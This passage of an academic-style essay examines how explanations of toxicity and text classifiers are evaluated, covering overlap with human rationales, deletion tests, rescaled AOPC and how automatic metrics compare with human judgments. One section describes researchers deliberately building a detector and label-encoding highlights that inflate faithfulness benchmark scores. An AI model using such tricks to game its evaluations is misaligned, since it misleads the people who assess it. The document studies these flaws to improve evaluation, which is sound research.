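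Sen and colleagues give two views of whether overlap is useful to moderators. They first write that overlap can help people decide whether to accept a spellchecker's suggestions, but can't tell moderators much about subjective concepts such as sexism or hate speech. Later they include content moderators among the users who might reasonably compare a model's explanations with human rationales to see how well the model reproduces human decision-making, provided that the measure gives some words more weight than others. The two views are compatible if overlap with human marks helps moderators only once there is some agreement about what counts as hateful. Sen and colleagues also describe users for whom overlap is plainly the wrong measure. For example, a social scientist may train a classifier to discover patterns that nobody had noticed, and would hope for explanations that no annotator would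 have marked.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the purpose is to justify the label, overlap is relevant evidence, but the highlights need not come from the classifier. A platform could use one model to flag posts and a separate span tagger to highlight the offensive words, and this might well serve moderators better. It would be honest as long as nobody presented the highlights as the classifier's reasons. Someone who wants to check the classifier for bias or contest its decision does need those reasons, so the premise holds for them.

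### Do classifiers use the words that people mark?

The most serious reply to the argument is the empirical claim that people and classifiers rely on the same words most of the time. Many toxic comments contain explicit insults, and annotators mark words like "idiot", which are also excellent clues to the label. If the claim holds, overlap would be a reasonable stand-in for faithfulness.

A result in ToxCCIn supports this. Xiang and colleagues also used BERT-SP, the version trained only on marked spans, to classify whole posts by their highest token score. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic posts, was 0.814, compared with 0.813 for an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the post labels. In this dataset, then, training on marked spans predicted the post labels as well as training on the labels themselves.

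Similar evidence comes from the opposite direction, where a classifier that had learned only which posts are toxic highlighted words about as well as a model trained on the words people mark. For TOXICSPANS, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text both forwards and backwards, on post labels alone, and highlighted the words with high attention weights. These highlights had an overlap score of 57.7, which rose to 58.8 when they added 80,000 labelled posts to the training data. The same type of network scored 58.9 when they trained it directly on the marked spans. They did tune the cut-off for attention on held-out data, and since nearly half the comments have no gold span, leaving comments blank may account for much of both models' scores.

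Some teams in the SemEval competition also extracted explanations from toxicity classifiers and submitted them as toxic spans. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected the scores:

| Classifier | Source of the highlighted words | Character F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | SHAP | 59.87 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 59.21 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 58.88 |
| LSTM | Attention | 50.07 |
| LSTM (another team) | Attention | 49.70 |
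| LSTM | Word removal | 38.29 |

(A support vector machine is, like logistic regression, a classifier that predates neural networks in common use. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word.)

The top three scores come from three different classifiers and are within one point of each other, as one would expect if all three classifiers relied on common insults. However, two plain word lists, which use no classifier, scored 61.07 and 64.98 on the same test, so this agreement is only weak evidence of what the classifiers relied on.

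There is also clear evidence that classifiers use words outside the marked spans. Jonathan Rusert, whose system produced two of the LSTM results, examined his errors in *NLP UIOWA at Semeval-2021 Task 5* (Rusert, 2021). In the comment "'Trump is up to the task' LMAO, you are an idiot", his best single system highlighted "Trump", which Rusert attributes to how often the name occurs in the toxic comments of the training data. He found harmless words with similar learned associations in 19 of 100 sampled texts with false highlights. The competition counts these highlights as errors because annotators did not mark the words, but they may correctly show what the classifier used. The system highlighted only words that received above-average attention and also came up in a search for the words whose removal lowers the toxicity score most. A platform would want to know that its classifier reacts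 to a politician's name, but the overlap score penalises an explanation for showing this.

The evidence supports a qualified version of the reply. People and classifiers probably agree on the main word in most comments with explicit insults, but the exceptions include identity terms and names, where an unfaithful explanation does the most harm.

### A poor method or an unusual classifier

When an explanation has a low overlap score, the method may have misdescribed the classifier, or the classifier may have relied on words that people would not mark. The relation between the three sets *H*, *R* and *G* shows why the score cannot separate these possibilities. One minus the intersection over union of two sets is a distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Distances obey the triangle inequality:

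*d*(*H*, *G*) ≤ *d*(*H*, *R*) + *d*(*R*, *G*)

The overlap score measures the left side. On the right, *d*(*H*, *R*) is the error of the explanation method and *d*(*R*, *G*) is the gap between the classifier's grounds and the human ones. If overlap is 0.2, the left side is 0.8, so the two terms on the right add up to at least 0.8, and either term could account for all of it. A perfect score is no more informative about faithfulness, because *H* and *G* are then identical and the method's error equals the gap between the classifier's grounds and the human ones, however large that gap is.

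Rusert's experiments come close to isolating the effect of the explanation method. He trained one LSTM on the competition's comments and non-toxic comments from another source, then explained its decisions in two ways. The attention method highlighted every word with above-average attention. The removal method tried deleting each word in turn, removed the one whose deletion lowered the toxicity probability most, and repeated this until the classifier no longer classified the comment as toxic; the removed words were the explanation. Attention scored 50.07 and removal 38.29. Because the classifier was the same, the gap of almost 12 points must come from how he extracted the highlights.

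Part of the reason may be that the removal method is designed to stop once the classifier changes its verdict. If a comment contains "stupid", "poser" and "fool", and removing "stupid" is enough to change the verdict, the method highlights one word where annotators marked three. It could still have correctly identified the word that tipped the decision. Pluciński and Klimczak suspect something similar of their attention-based system, which missed many marked words. They write that a single very toxic word may attract most of the attention because it is enough for the classifier to recognise the comment as toxic.

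It would be premature to conclude that attention is the better method. Rusert also trained the LSTM on five other collections of toxic, offensive or hateful text and tested it on the same comments:

| Training data | Attention | Word removal |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval comments | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| Offensive tweets (OLID) | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Abusive and hateful tweets (Founta) | 35.2 | 41.9 |
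| Posts from Gab | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Offensive and hateful tweets (Davidson) | 22.8 | 18.6 |

Attention and word removal each do better three times. The organisers wrote that methods applicable to any classifier did better than attention. This is true of LIME and SHAP but not of word removal, which is also applicable to any classifier and scored 38.29.

Some of the lost points have nothing to do with explanations. Rusert checked 100 texts in which his best single system had missed marked words, and in 75 of them the cause was an error in converting words to character positions. In the comment about Trump, the system had found "idiot", but the error shifted the highlight to "iot" and the punctuation after it.

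When two different classifiers get different overlap scores, even the cause of the gap is uncertain. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues compared their BiLSTM with a BERT classifier using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. BERT was the better classifier, with an AUC of 96.1% against 90.9%, but its overlap score was lower, at 49.1 against 57.7 for the BiLSTM.

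BERT may be the better classifier because it draws on context and on words that annotators don't mark. Alternatively, the researchers may have read its attention in an unsuitable way. They averaged the weights over all the attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights) in BERT's last layer, whereas the BiLSTM had an attention mechanism that earlier work had found reasonably good at picking out toxic words. Pluciński and Klimczak's results make the second explanation more plausible. They applied SHAP to a BERT classifier and got an overlap score of 59.87, while the attention weights of their LSTM scored 49.70, although the LSTM had the higher AUC (0.957 against 0.909). In both studies the better classifier had the lower overlap, but it was also paired with the less successful extraction method. The datasets differ, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it does mean that the 49.1 isn't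 proof that good classifiers have reasons unlike people's.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) reports the opposite relation. Of three classifiers tested on HateXplain, the most accurate also agreed best with the human marks, under two explanation methods. But the researchers had trained that classifier on the marks as well as the labels, so its higher overlap is unsurprising.

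A further difficulty is that training on marks can raise overlap in two ways. The classifier may begin to rely on the marked words, or the explanation may shift towards them while the classifier relies on the same words as before. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for attention weights that differ from human marks. As they raised the weight of this penalty from 0 to 100, IOU F1 rose from 0.019 to 0.572. Given the doubts about attention as an explanation, we can't infer that what the classifier relied on changed equally.

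Muscato and colleagues compared several BERT classifiers of this kind on HateXplain. Two had nearly the same accuracy, 0.704 and 0.696, but IOU F1 scores of 0.141 and 0.539. Removing the highlighted words lowered confidence more in the model with the lower overlap, but the other model did better on a companion test that keeps only the highlighted words. The large difference in agreement with people therefore came with no clear difference in faithfulness.

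Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, changed the classifier rather than the explanation method. They gave the model extra training examples that contained only the marked words, and trained it to respond more strongly to these than to random words from the same text. Explanations then agreed better with human marks, though accuracy fell, often only slightly. This approach is more promising for producing explanations that are both plausible and faithful. BERT-MT has a similar advantage over models with trained attention, because the token scores that Xiang and colleagues trained on the spans also determine the post's score.

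### What overlap is good for

Once people have marked a set of texts, scoring a new explanation method by overlap takes a few seconds and gives the same result every time. A user study costs money for every comparison, and the next group of participants may answer differently. Researchers can therefore use overlap to test dozens of cut-offs and settings, which would be impractical with human judges.

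Recent papers still use overlap for these reasons, but they usually make limited claims for it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) calls strong overlap "a good indicator that sensible rationales have been selected", and tests faithfulness separately by removing words. Talukdar and colleagues likewise describe human rationales as evidence for evaluation "rather than absolute causal ground truth". Both statements are compatible with the stronger objection, because words that make a sensible rationale may not be the ones the classifier relied on.

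Overlap is more informative when there is already good reason to believe that the explanation is faithful, because a low score can then reveal that the classifier relies on irrelevant words. In terms of the distances above, suppose that the explanation is at most 0.1 from the classifier's true grounds, and that its intersection over union with the marked span is 0.2, which is a distance of 0.8. The classifier's grounds must then be between 0.7 and 0.9 from the human ones, so the low score is evidence about the classifier. Logistic regression comes closest to having faithful explanations, because its word scores are the terms of the sum that produces the prediction. If its largest terms keep falling outside the marked spans, the model has learned something that people would not count as toxic.

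Comparing overlap across sets of texts can serve a similar purpose. Talukdar and colleagues calculate the average overlap for posts about each of eight groups, including women, Jews and refugees, and subtract the lowest average from the highest. A large gap might mean that the classifier reacts to the name of one group instead of to the abuse. It might also come from the explanation method, or from annotators who marked posts about that group differently. The gap is a reason to look at the posts, but identifying its cause takes other evidence.

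Overlap is crude even as a measure of plausibility, because it gives every marked word the same weight. Sen and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "He's not too bad", in which an annotator marks "not", "too" and "bad" as the reasons for a positive label. One explanation highlights "not" and "bad", and another "too" and "bad". Each contains two of the three marked words and nothing else, so both have a token F1 of 0.8. But the second omits the negation, so it suggests that the sentence is negative. Sen and colleagues also warn against comparing overlap across tasks. We should expect a classifier of moral values to score lower than a classifier of film reviews, simply because people find it harder to tie a moral judgement to particular words.

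### "Brown" and the limits of a list of words

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a classifier's reasons are a set of words, each of which an explanation either names or omits. BERT-MT's mistake on "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man" shows where this assumption fails. "Brown" had the highest score whichever noun Xiang and colleagues substituted for "suspect", but that score ranged from 0.141 with "mom" to 0.972 with "scammer".

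An explanation that names the top word would therefore highlight "brown" every time. A reader who thought "brown" was the whole reason would expect the same label for every version, and would be wrong about the ones with "mom" and "girl". The noun affects the label by changing the score of "brown", so it does not appear in the explanation.

The word "never" was another hidden influence on the score. Xiang and colleagues first deleted it to test whether the negation had confused the model. The score rose from 0.527 to 0.762, so "never" had been making the comment look less toxic. A method that highlights only the most toxic words cannot show this. They conclude that the model seems to have learned a correlation between "brown" and the noun in that position. They tested a few hand-picked nouns in a single sentence, so it is unclear how common such effects are.

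Jacovi and Goldberg write that heat maps over words can be faithful if some parts of the input matter more than others and if the parts contribute independently of each other. The second condition fails for this comment. A better account of the decision would be that the model reacts to "brown" when it describes someone in a sentence about suspects, prisoners or scammers. Highlighting "brown" and "suspect" together would only hint at that pattern. Even that improvement would not raise an overlap score, because any highlight on a harmless comment scores 0.

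## Tests that remove words and watch the classifier

Deletion tests remove the highlighted words, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. They need no human annotations and work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, so they can help check whether "brown" was the right word to highlight in BERT-MT's mistake, which overlap cannot do. They are now the standard automatic check on whether an explanation is faithful.

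### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *x* be the text, *R* the highlighted words and *p* the probability that the classifier gives to the label it originally predicted. The two usual scores come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of text classifiers:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R* alone)

An explanation scores well when comprehensiveness is high, meaning the classifier lost much of its confidence once the words were removed, and sufficiency is low, meaning the words alone were nearly enough for the original prediction. Some researchers reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, which makes numbers from different papers easy to misread.

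The earlier classifier, which flags "I am a gay man and you are an idiot" mainly because of "gay", might give the whole sentence a 0.90 probability of being toxic. This probability and the others in the table are invented.

| Highlight | Without the word | Only the word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "idiot" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

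Both scores favour "gay", the true explanation, whereas overlap would favour "idiot".

Comprehensiveness can also be negative. Deleting "never" from the sentence about the "brown" man raised BERT-MT's score by 0.235, so a highlight on "never" would have a comprehensiveness of −0.235.

Both scores depend on how much text an explanation highlights. Highlighting the whole text gives a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and removing it leaves nothing to support the prediction. ERASER therefore also averages the scores over several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

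### Human rationales often fail

Overlap scores assume that human rationales are the right answer, in which case the rationales should also do well on deletion tests. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) checked this on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. Three involve classifying a single text: personal attacks in Wikipedia comments (WikiAttack), and sentiment in film-review snippets (SST) and full reviews (Movie). The others pair a text with a question or claim: reading comprehension (MultiRC), fact-checking (FEVER) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (E-SNLI). For SST, the researchers derived the rationales from people's ratings of individual phrases.

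On each dataset they trained logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT). They defined sufficiency as one minus the loss of confidence, counting negative losses as 0, so higher sufficiency is better.

Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, although in four of the six datasets they were supposed to contain all the relevant evidence. RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier on every dataset, yet on five of the six, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or the random forest. Comprehensiveness showed the opposite pattern and was very low for the older classifiers. Ranking the four classifiers by sufficiency would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by comprehensiveness.

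The annotators caused some of the failures. In one FEVER example, about the year of an album's release, they didn't mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, they marked only one. That attack was enough for the prediction (sufficiency 1.0), but removing it changed almost nothing (comprehensiveness 0.001) because the other attack remained.

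Carton and colleagues blame the metric for a different kind of failure. In one E-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. Annotators marked those two contradictory words, but sufficiency was 0.002, apparently because RoBERTa had not learned the contrast. That score is unfair as a judgment of the human rationale but seems right as a measure of faithfulness, since the two words were not enough for this classifier.

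### Correcting for the empty text

Another misleading result came from the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", in which annotators had nothing to mark. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even when it receives no words, so an empty rationale looks like an excellent explanation of that label.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by running the classifier on an empty text, written ∅ below. Apart from their rule that no score may fall below 0 or exceed 1, the corrected scores are

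corrected sufficiency = [*p*(*R* alone) − *p*(∅)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(∅)]

corrected comprehensiveness = [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *R*)] / [*p*(*x*) − *p*(∅)]

Suppose two classifiers give their label a probability of 0.9 on the whole text and 0.7 on the highlighted words. Both have an uncorrected sufficiency of 0.8. On an empty text, the first gives the label a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.1. The corrected sufficiency is then 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33, for the first classifier and 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, for the second. The highlighted words contributed much more to the second classifier's prediction.

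After the correction, rationales for harmless Wikipedia comments were barely more informative than an empty text. The correction also removed the general advantage that weaker classifiers had in sufficiency. But logistic regression still scored very high on SST because its probabilities there were often only 0.5 to 0.7, which made the denominator small and the corrected scores large.

The correction does not make the scores stable either. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its corrected scores kept changing, in some cases considerably. The same human rationales can therefore score differently on two equally accurate snapshots of the same classifier.

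### Texts the classifier never learned to read

Removing "gay" and "idiot" from the example leaves "I am a man and you are an", which nobody would post. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examine what follows from testing classifiers on such texts. Earlier critics had objected that you can't tell whether confidence falls because information is missing or because the text looks strange. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing, because for a given trained classifier the removal clearly changed the output.

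Their own objection is that training never taught the classifier how to respond to such texts, so its response depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. To test an explanation, one replaces the word with a mask token that never occurred in the training data, so every score depends on an output the model had no chance to learn.

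Their remedy is to add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and changed the explanation scores drastically. But it only helps people who control the training, because a platform checking a classifier already in use would have to retrain it and would then be testing a different classifier.

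Carton and colleagues found signs of the same problem. On four of their six datasets, RoBERTa classified human rationales more accurately after training on rationales alone than after training on full texts. The difference was significant on E-SNLI. Some rationales therefore contained evidence that the classifier trained on full texts failed to use, perhaps because it had not been trained on fragments.

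### Redundant words and unequal limits

A correct highlight can score almost zero on comprehensiveness when the text contains redundant evidence, as in the Wikipedia comment with two attacks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that such effects also prevent scores from being compared between classifiers.

They use a version of the test that removes words one by one, starting with the word the explanation ranks highest, and averages the loss over all the steps. For a text of *N* words, the result is

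AOPC = (1/*N*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without the top *i* words)], summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*

They apply AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) to simple models with four inputs, whose output is 1 when all the inputs are present and 0 when none is. One model adds up contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the inputs in that order produces cumulative losses of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. Another model adds up 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which gives losses of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and an average of 0.90. Both explanations rank the inputs perfectly, and the second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer of them.

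Redundancy lowers the limit further. A third model outputs 0.7 if at least one of two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if at least one of two others is. Removing the inputs in the best possible order produces losses of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, so no explanation can score above 0.60. For a fourth model, which requires both inputs of each pair, the best possible score is 0.925. The correction by Carton and colleagues cannot remove these differences, because all four models have the same output as one another on the full text, and also on the empty text.

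Real classifiers differ at least as much. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on other data. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for RoBERTa but poor for BERT. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared such scores across models, including the study by Resck and colleagues on training classifiers with marked words.

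Edin and colleagues propose finding the best and worst orders for removing each text's words, then rescaling the score so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. Trying every order is impossible for all but very short texts, so they use an approximate search. Rescaling generally changed the ranking of classifiers much more than the ranking of explanation methods within one classifier. For comprehensiveness on a set of news texts, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.25 for classifiers but 0.90 for explanation methods (1 would mean the ranking stayed the same).

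### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Researchers who choose classifiers by their deletion scores may end up with ones that merely behave well in the test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) build an extreme case in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They put a second model in front of an ordinary classifier to detect whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed. Complete texts go to the classifier as usual. The system assigns full confidence to the original label when it receives only the highlighted words, and zero confidence when those words have been removed.

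Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same, but the scores soar. On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose as follows:

| Source of the highlight | Ordinary classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words score higher than LIME's explanations of the ordinary classifier. The detector is a deliberate cheat, but experiments by Hase and colleagues show that training without any intent to cheat can also change how a classifier responds to incomplete texts. A higher score after training therefore doesn't establish that the explanations of ordinary texts have improved.

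One defence is to have a separate model, trained on incomplete texts, predict the label from the highlighted words, as EVAL-X does. Hsia and colleagues defeated this test too, using explanations that encode the label. For example, a system could highlight a full stop whenever it predicts a positive review and a comma whenever it predicts a negative one. The separate model could then learn to predict the label from the punctuation, even though the punctuation gives no evidence for it.

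Explanation methods can also optimise the scores. Hase and colleagues wrote a search program that tries many sets of words and keeps those that score best on the test. It beat the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. It is reasonable to want such explanations, but a test used to select the words is not independent evidence that they are good.

### When overlap and deletion scores diverge

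The two HateXplain classifiers that had similar accuracy but very different overlap came from a larger comparison by Muscato and colleagues, which used both kinds of score. They trained BERT models on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Some models learned from the majority's labels and marks, and others from versions that preserve disagreement, for example by giving a word more weight when more annotators marked it.

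They compared two main training methods. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) teaches the model to fill in hidden parts of the human marks before it learns the labels. Supervised rational attention (SRA), from Eilertsen and colleagues, penalises attention that differs from the marks. All explanations came from the model's attention weights. The table gives some results on HateXplain, where higher is better for both scores.

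| Classifier | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| SRA, graded marks | 0.681 | 0.406 |
| SRA, majority marks | 0.651 | 0.417 |
| MRP, graded marks | 0.552 | 0.370 |
| MRP, majority marks | 0.504 | 0.479 |
| Original HateXplain method | 0.411 | 0.424 |

The classifier that ranks first on overlap and the one that ranks first on comprehensiveness each rank next to last on the other measure. On the Portuguese comments, however, SRA with majority marks led on both (0.745 and 0.454). Neither score therefore predicts the other. Some gaps are small, and the researchers used a single random seed, so another training run might reorder classifiers with close scores.

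Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were negatively correlated across the HateXplain classifiers (−0.52). Muscato and colleagues use the version of sufficiency in which lower is better, so classifiers that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, although they call this a trade-off.

The disagreement was greater between two versions of the same test. Besides deleting words, the researchers weakened each word's internal representation in proportion to its attention weight, so they didn't need a cut-off. On HateXplain, the correlation between the two versions of sufficiency was −0.46, so classifiers that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. These correlations are rough because they are based on only about ten classifiers.

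Overlap and deletion scores also diverge for language models that explain themselves. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify a text and, if the answer was right, to list the words that supported it. Agreement with human rationales depended heavily on the task. Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for short film reviews, but ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 for news articles about forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 for climate claims.

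Brandl and Eberle then gradually masked the words chosen by the models and by people in the reviews and news articles, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. The models' choices were overall at least as faithful as the human ones, especially over the first tenth of the text. Low agreement with people therefore did not mean that the models had named irrelevant words. In the news articles, the preference sometimes fell and then recovered as more words were masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

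They also report that self-explanations identified the first few important words better than two standard methods for scoring words. That comparison is less convincing because the self-explanations were unordered lists, and the researchers masked first whichever listed words lowered the preference most. For the standard methods, they followed each method's own ranking. Masking the self-explanation words in random order had a weaker effect. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because the researchers ordered those words in the same favourable way. These results don't cover wrong predictions or the much larger models now in use.

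### When the tests disagree about one classifier

Faithfulness tests can rank explanations differently even for a single classifier and a single text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* with a constructed model whose four inputs can be thought of as words. They compare comprehensiveness and sufficiency with infidelity, which measures how badly the word scores predict changes in the output. In this example, infidelity is the average squared difference between each word's score and the change in output when only that word is removed. The model's output for the full text is 20.

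| Two top-ranked words | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity and comprehensiveness give their best scores to different explanations. Removing word 3 alone lowers the output by only 2, and removing word 4 alone lowers it by 1, so an explanation does better on infidelity if it gives both words low scores. Removing both words together lowers the output by 19, so an explanation does better on comprehensiveness if it ranks them first. The example proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common in real classifiers.

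Shanklin and colleagues argue that no test is correct in general, because a highlight may mean either that the prediction depends on these words or that these words would be enough for it. They think which meaning matters has to depend on the explanation's purpose, and discuss the notices in which American lenders must give the main reasons for refusing credit.

In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-like method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. But an applicant checking the file for errors would want to know that correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either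 of the listed reasons.

The same reasoning applies to toxicity. A user who wants to know which words to change so that a post stays up needs words whose removal would alter the decision, so comprehensiveness is the more relevant test. Sufficiency is more relevant to an auditor who suspects that the word "gay" alone is enough to trigger a flag.

### Comparing BERT-MT with logistic regression

The two classifiers in ToxCCIn would be especially hard to compare by raw deletion scores, because one takes the maximum of its word scores and the other adds them up. Suppose that both give the comment "Stupid idiot." a toxicity score of 0.97, and that "idiot" is the highest-scoring word in each. In BERT-MT, let "idiot" score 0.97 and "stupid" 0.95, and assume that neither changes when the other word is missing. In logistic regression, let the weights be 3 and 1.5, with a constant of −1. An explanation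 that highlights "idiot" then gets these results:

| Classifier | Without "idiot" | Only "idiot" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-MT | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

Logistic regression scores better on comprehensiveness and BERT-MT scores better on sufficiency, although the highlight correctly marks the top word for both. The difference comes from how the classifiers combine words. With the rescaling proposed by Edin and colleagues, ranking "idiot" above "stupid" gets a perfect score for both, because no other order would do better.

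Deletion tests are still useful for studying a single classifier. If removing the highlighted words changes its output much more than removing the same number of random words, the highlights contain words that affect its decisions. The tests can also compare explanation methods on that classifier, as long as nobody has tuned the classifier or the methods to the test. On the film reviews used by Hsia and colleagues, for example, LIME scored 0.38 and random words scored 0.01, which is good evidence that LIME found words the classifier depended on.

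Comparing classifiers requires rescaled scores, and even those need careful interpretation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method that Edin and colleagues tried reached a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT classifier but only 0.44 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews. They suspect that RoBERTa combines words in ways that current explanation methods do not capture. The gap therefore reflects how well the method suits each classifier. For BERT-MT and logistic regression, which each supply their own word scores, a rescaled test could show which classifier's scores come closer to its own best possible word ranking.

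## Whether automatic scores agree with human judges

Xiang and colleagues ran a user study partly because they objected that nobody had annotated the spans as an interpretation, and partly because of "other known issues in automated evaluation". For these issues they cited two papers on text generation, in which a program turns structured information into sentences. Both papers compare automatic scores for those sentences with human ratings, and neither is about explanations.

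### Ratings of generated sentences

*Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 automatic metrics on 2,460 sentences about restaurants and hotels. Three systems generated the sentences from short lists of facts, such as a hotel's name and whether it has internet access. The best-known metrics, including BLEU, measure how many words and word sequences a sentence shares with human-written sentences based on the same facts. Three crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 to 6 for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

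For individual sentences, no metric correlated strongly with the human ratings. The highest rank correlation, 0.33, came from counting the words in each sentence, and only for one system on one dataset. The best result for a metric that uses human-written sentences was 0.30, and random numbers reached 0.09. The researchers also used the metrics to predict which of two sentences people had rated higher, or whether the two were tied. These predictions were right 30.6% to 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% to 44.5% for random scores.

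One system produced "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", while the human version was "the donatello has internet". Raters gave the system's sentence a 6, but its scores on the word-overlap metrics, converted to the same scale, were below 1.5.

Average scores for whole systems agreed better with human judges. Two systems competed on each dataset, and the one with more word overlap had the higher average informativeness rating all three times. Novikova and colleagues conclude that metrics are reliable at this level, but with only three comparisons, chance alone would produce this result one time in eight. On quality, where the differences were small, the system with more word overlap was rated higher only once.

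*A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (Manning, Wein and Schneider, 2020) compared more systems. AMR is a notation that represents the meaning of a sentence as a graph. Nine annotators who knew the notation rated the output of five systems for 100 graphs, using sliders from 0 to 100. They rated fluency, which is how good the English was, and adequacy, which is how well the sentence expressed the meaning of the graph. The BLEU scores in the table are for the full test set of 1,371 sentences.

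| System | Fluency | Adequacy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstas | 78.1 | 81.5 | 33.7 |
| Zhu | 71.6 | 74.1 | 31.3 |
| Ribeiro | 67.1 | 64.4 | 26.4 |
| Guo | 62.1 | 68.5 | 26.3 |
| Manning | 36.9 | 54.1 | 9.7 |

BLEU and the four other metrics in the study agreed with people on the top two systems and on the worst one. They scored Ribeiro and Guo almost equally, and people were also divided on these two, preferring one for fluency and the other for adequacy. For individual sentences, the metrics' correlations with human ratings were 0.32 to 0.47 for fluency and 0.43 to 0.60 for adequacy. The average correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.51 for fluency and 0.65 for adequacy. The best metric therefore matched human ratings almost as well as a second annotator did, although its task was easier because it was compared with the average of two ratings.

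This paper found automatic scores "mostly successful" at ranking systems, so it is weak support for a general distrust of them. It argues for human raters because they noticed things that a single score doesn't show. For example, Manning's rule-based system came last overall, but annotators marked missing information in only 17.5% of its sentences, compared with 34.5% to 47% for the others.

ToxCCIn compared classifiers by their average overlap scores over 8,000 comments and did not use overlap to grade single explanations. The two papers it cites found automatic scores more dependable for comparing systems this way than for grading single explanations, so they give less reason to doubt its overlap results than the citation suggests. They do support checking metrics against human judgments, which is still uncommon. According to *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), most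 papers on natural language generation either have no human evaluation or don't check whether it correlates with their automatic scores.

### What a weak correlation counts against

In text generation, a weak correlation with human ratings is evidence against the metric, because a sentence is fluent if competent readers find it fluent, and the annotators who judged adequacy could compare each sentence with its graph. People who judge a highlight see the text and the highlighted words, but not how the classifier reached its decision.

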